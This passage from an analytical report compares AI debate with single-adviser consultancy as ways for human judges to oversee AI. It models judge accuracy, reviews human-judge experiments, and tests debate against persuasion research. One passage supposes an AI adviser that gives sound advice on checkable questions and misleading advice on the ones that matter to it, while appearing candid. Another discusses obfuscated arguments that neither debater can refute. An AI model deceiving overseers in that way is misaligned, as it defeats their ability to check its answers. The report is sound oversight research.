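| Wrong | 74.7% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| All judges | 83.9% | 70.1% | 37.4% |

Judges whose initial answer was correct did almost as well after a debate as after hearing only a consultant who argued for that answer, but a consultant who argued for the wrong answer persuaded half of them to change their answer. Judges whose initial answer was wrong did far better with a consultant who argued for the correct answer than with a debate.

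### How accuracy depends on the adviser

The following model is this report's own calculation. Let b be the judges' starting accuracy, q the probability that the consultant argues for the truth, h the gain in accuracy from a right consultant and d the loss from a wrong one. Then

accuracy = b + qh − (1 − q)d.

Judges' accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.9% when the consultant was right, so h is 22.0 points. It fell from 60.9% to 37.4% when the consultant was wrong, so d is 23.5 points. When consultants are right half the time (q = 1/2), the gain and the loss almost cancel, which is why consultancy left overall accuracy close to where it began.

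Now suppose a new style of argument, such as answering objections, adds s points to both h and d. Accuracy changes by

qs − (1 − q)s = (2q − 1)s,

which is zero at q = 1/2, the rate in a standard consultancy experiment. In a debate both sides can use the style, so sidedness effects can't by themselves explain why debate does better.

The model also shows how reliable a single adviser must be to match debate. Compared with a right consultant, debate costs the judges 13.8 points (83.9% against 70.1%). Compared with a wrong one, it saves them 32.7. The two balance when

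13.8q = 32.7(1 − q),

which gives a q of about 0.7. If judges behaved as they did in the experiment, an adviser that is right more than 70% of the time would serve them better on average than a debate. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.83, treating the sessions as independent. The debate judges also started almost two points ahead, and adjusting for that lowers the estimate to about 0.67.

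Judges would probably behave differently, though. People who learn that an adviser is usually right will trust it more, which raises both h and d.

Right consultants helped mainstream judges and sceptics about equally, by 23 and 21 points, but wrong consultants hurt mainstream judges by 35 points and sceptics by only 11. The mainstream judges' poor results with consultancy therefore came almost entirely from believing wrong consultants.

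### A credible adviser that is wrong

Most developers hope to build advisers that are right much more than half the time. Giving such an adviser a more persuasive style raises average accuracy, which can hide a growing problem.

Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100, and judges respond to it as they did to the consultants. They accept 83.9% of its right answers and 62.6% of its wrong ones, so they get about 79 questions right. The developer then trains the adviser to raise and rebut objections, which adds eight percentage points to both acceptance rates. This is the difference that corresponds to an r of .08 in a binomial effect size display. With the higher rates, the judges get almost 86 questions right.

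| Mistakes per 100 questions | Original style | Two-sided style |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects right advice | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Judge accepts wrong advice | 6.3 | 7.1 |

The judges make fewer mistakes overall, but they accept more false answers, which now make up half of their mistakes, up from less than a third. A developer who tracked only average accuracy or user satisfaction would see an improvement.

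Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do. If an error does five times as much harm on the questions the adviser gets wrong, the adviser has to be right about 92% of the time, instead of 70%, to match debate. The model also treats q as fixed, but an AI system trying to mislead people could give good advice on questions they can check and bad advice on the few that matter to it. Because it regularly mentions objections, the bad advice would look as candid as the good.

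### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate can help judges who start with no useful idea of the answer, but only if true answers beat false ones when an opponent can reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) made this their central claim, arguing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They added that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

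One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are up to about a billion (2³⁰). The judge can't check this, but can ask how many are in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too. The opponent points to it, and the debater has to split that half again. After 30 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. A debater who gave the right total is never forced to give a false count.

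The general argument compares what each procedure demands of a false answer. A consultant wins if

there is an argument x that the judge accepts.

In a short debate, the first debater wins only if

there is an argument x that the judge accepts after every possible reply y.

Irving and colleagues prove that, in theory, further rounds of replies make a large difference for a judge who has limited time but makes no mistakes. With a single advocate, such a judge can settle the questions in a class called NP, whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. If two debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that includes NP as well as problems like who will win a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

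Irving and colleagues don't discuss two-sided messages. But a refutational message fits the first of these conditions, not the second, because its author chooses which objections to raise.

*AI Safety via Debate* tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. Each debater first named a digit, and one had to name a wrong digit. The classifier recognized 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate, even though the researchers counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the classifier. The honest debater won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

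This result measures accuracy, but in a setting that favours the truth, because a debater can choose a misleading pixel but can't invent one. Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with people, in which the judge decided whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. A liar who called a cat's green eye a blade of grass then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but reported no formal results.

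### Objections to the claim

Irving and colleagues themselves raised several objections, including belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Another was that a debate follows only one line of argument, so the honest debater may have to rely on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. Carro and colleagues later tried a version of this with people who had read the same debate. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. The weighting added little, since a simple majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time.

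Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Refuting one of ten studies on fluoride should barely change a resident's mind, but in the original proposal a debater can win by finding one flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater was overconfident in it. They admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

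The debaters must also be about equally able, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Developers can arrange this by using two copies of the same model. But equal ability doesn't help if an argument is so long that neither copy can find its flaw. Researchers call such arguments "obfuscated arguments", and they undermine the original idea that a judge can accept an argument when the opponent fails to refute it. Michael and colleagues leave the question of how serious this problem is in practice to future debates on harder questions. They also dropped a rule from the original proposal, under which judges automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. Without that rule, a debater caught in a lie may still win on other points.

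The type of question matters too. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy. According to the paper, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to beat the correct answer in debates about such choices.

Carro and colleagues think one of their results could challenge the claim that lies are hard to defend. They had panels of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it, with some judges instructed to hold a true general belief and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed (18.7% and 25.8%). The result is only weak evidence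 about the claim, because it comes from outnumbered judges giving way to a majority rather than debaters refuting each other, and the models may have been following their instructions.

### Testing the claim with people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, argues that only experiments can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning, emotion and bias. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI systems so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for better models. *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, which summarizes their argument, adds that some problems may appear only in realistic settings, such as natural-language discussion of questions about values. Michael and colleagues later ran an experiment with student debaters in place of AI systems, but the questions were about short stories rather than values.

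Irving and colleagues originally proposed that debaters choose which answer to defend, and both could choose the same one. In these experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the false answer, because if honest debaters beat every liar, a system trained to win should learn to be honest.

The COVID-19 results allow a rough test of whether opposition weakens lies more than truths. Without an opponent, consultants arguing for the right answer won over 74.7% of the judges who had disagreed with them, and consultants arguing for the wrong answer won over 50.7%, a gap of 24 points. In debates, the corresponding figures were 44.8% and 15.2%, a gap of about 30 points. The six-point increase is smaller than its standard error of about eight points.

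With an opponent present, the wrong side lost 70% of its converts and the right side lost only 40%. These percentages support the claim less than they seem to, because wrong consultants had fewer converts to lose. If an opponent had taken the same 33 points from both sides, judges would still have been right in about 67% of debates, compared with the actual 70%. We can therefore explain most of debate's advantage in this experiment without assuming that lies are especially vulnerable to rebuttal. True answers were already more persuasive, most judges started out right, and an opponent made judges slower to change their minds.

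Even the advantage that true claims had when no opponent argued against them may not apply to other questions. The researchers had found better web pages for the true claims than for the false ones, and judges whose first answer was right may have had better reasons for it than judges whose first answer was wrong.

### Five predictions from sidedness research

Some findings and textbook rules from sidedness research suggest what to expect from AI debates, although the research wasn't designed to predict their results. The table compares five such predictions with the accuracy results.

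| Prediction | Debate data | How close is the analogy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal matters | Silent | Loose, because an opponent and not the author chooses the objections |
| Opposed audiences gain most | Mostly disagree | Loose, because every judge agrees with one of the debaters |
| Educated audiences gain most | Silent | Fairly close, if researchers reported education |
| Hearing both sides protects correct beliefs | Agree | Moderate, because no attack comes later |
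| Credibility rises | Silent | Loose, because researchers measured judges' confidence in their own answers |

The prediction about rebuttal comes from the finding that messages persuade better when they answer an objection than when they leave it unanswered. Testing it in AI debate would mean comparing debate with double consultancy, which neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues did with human judges. The closest evidence is that consultants arguing for the right answer on COVID-19 claims presented conflicting evidence more often than those arguing for the wrong one, for 52% to 56% of claims compared with 43% to 48%. This could mean that it is easier to confront the other side when you are right, or only that the consultants arguing for the right answer had better sources.

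A ten-point advantage in accuracy for debate corresponds to an r of about .11, which happens to be close to the average of .08 for refutational messages. This similarity does not confirm the predictions, because the .08 measures persuasiveness rather than accuracy.

The old advice to give both sides to people who disagree can be tested in two ways, depending on which judges count as opposed. If they are the judges whose first answer was wrong, debate helped them no more than consultancy did, since each procedure corrected a little under half of them. If they are the COVID-19 sceptics, debate's advantage was smaller among them than among mainstream judges, though the difference could be due to chance.

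Consultants and debaters differed more clearly in how often they changed judges' minds. Consultants persuaded 60% of the judges who had disagreed with them, whether or not the consultant was right. In debates, the debater arguing against the judge's first answer persuaded only 26%. The 60% rate suggests that most of these judges were quite easy to persuade when nobody defended their side, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant frequently triggered resistance.

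Sidedness researchers have also found that two-sided messages make people with strong attitudes more open to other views. Debate, however, seems to help most when judges are unsure. In the COVID-19 experiment, its advantage over consultancy was 20 points among judges with low initial confidence (76.7% against 56.4%) and 7 points among those with high confidence (70.7% against 63.4%). Carro and colleagues also found that judges who began less confident gained more from debate, by about four points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The debate results are compatible with the sidedness finding, because people can become more open to other views without becoming more accurate.

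The debate results provide little evidence on the prediction about education. Rahman and colleagues knew their human judges' education, because they included it in the personas they gave to AI judges, but their main results don't report accuracy by education. Comparing more and less capable AI judges isn't a good substitute, because models differ in many ways that schooling doesn't explain, such as a bias towards the first speaker. The prediction also rests mostly on the Army's wartime experiment, and later meta-analyses found no substantial influence of education, so a negative result would not be surprising.

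The best-supported prediction is that hearing both sides protects correct beliefs. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics did so in about 11% and 15%, and their overall pattern of changes didn't differ significantly between the two procedures. The protective effect resembles that in the 1953 experiment about Soviet bombs, where students who had heard both sides were less swayed by a second speaker.

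But inoculation prepares people for a later attack, whereas a debate judge hears the attack and the defence together before giving her verdict. None of these experiments had another persuader challenge the verdict a week later to see whether it lasted. Defending a wrong answer can also protect it. Only 25% of judges whose first answer was wrong kept it when a consultant argued unopposed for the right one, compared with 55% in debates, where someone defended the wrong answer. We would expect this from McGuire's experiments, because he wrote his rebuttals without regard for the evidence.

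The main results of both studies include judges' confidence in their own answers, but not ratings of the advocates' credibility, meaning how honest or expert they seemed. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a consultant and 9.9 with a debate. A consultant could produce this result by seeming trustworthy, but also by supplying arguments that the judge remembers without thinking highly of the source.

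People's confidence after a debate was at least somewhat informative about whether they had judged correctly. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments with a confidence of 75 or more, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left fewer than three in ten judgments. A supervisor could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts need a second opinion, as long as debaters don't learn to make judges confident in false answers.

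### Do debate researchers cite this work?

The psychology that debate researchers cite is mostly about how people reason. Irving and colleagues cite several studies of belief bias but none of sidedness. Carro and colleagues cite research on confirmation bias, the order in which people receive evidence, and the wisdom of crowds, but none on sidedness. Rahman and colleagues classify their advocates' strategies with a scheme from research on changing conspiracy beliefs. They don't cite Hovland, Lumsdaine, McGuire, Allen, O'Keefe or Eisend.

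Therefore, none of these researchers set out to test the five predictions. The agreement on protecting correct beliefs is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction, because it depends on an analogy chosen after the results were known. Researchers could easily fill two of the gaps by reporting accuracy by education and by asking judges to rate each advocate's honesty and expertise before telling them which one was right.
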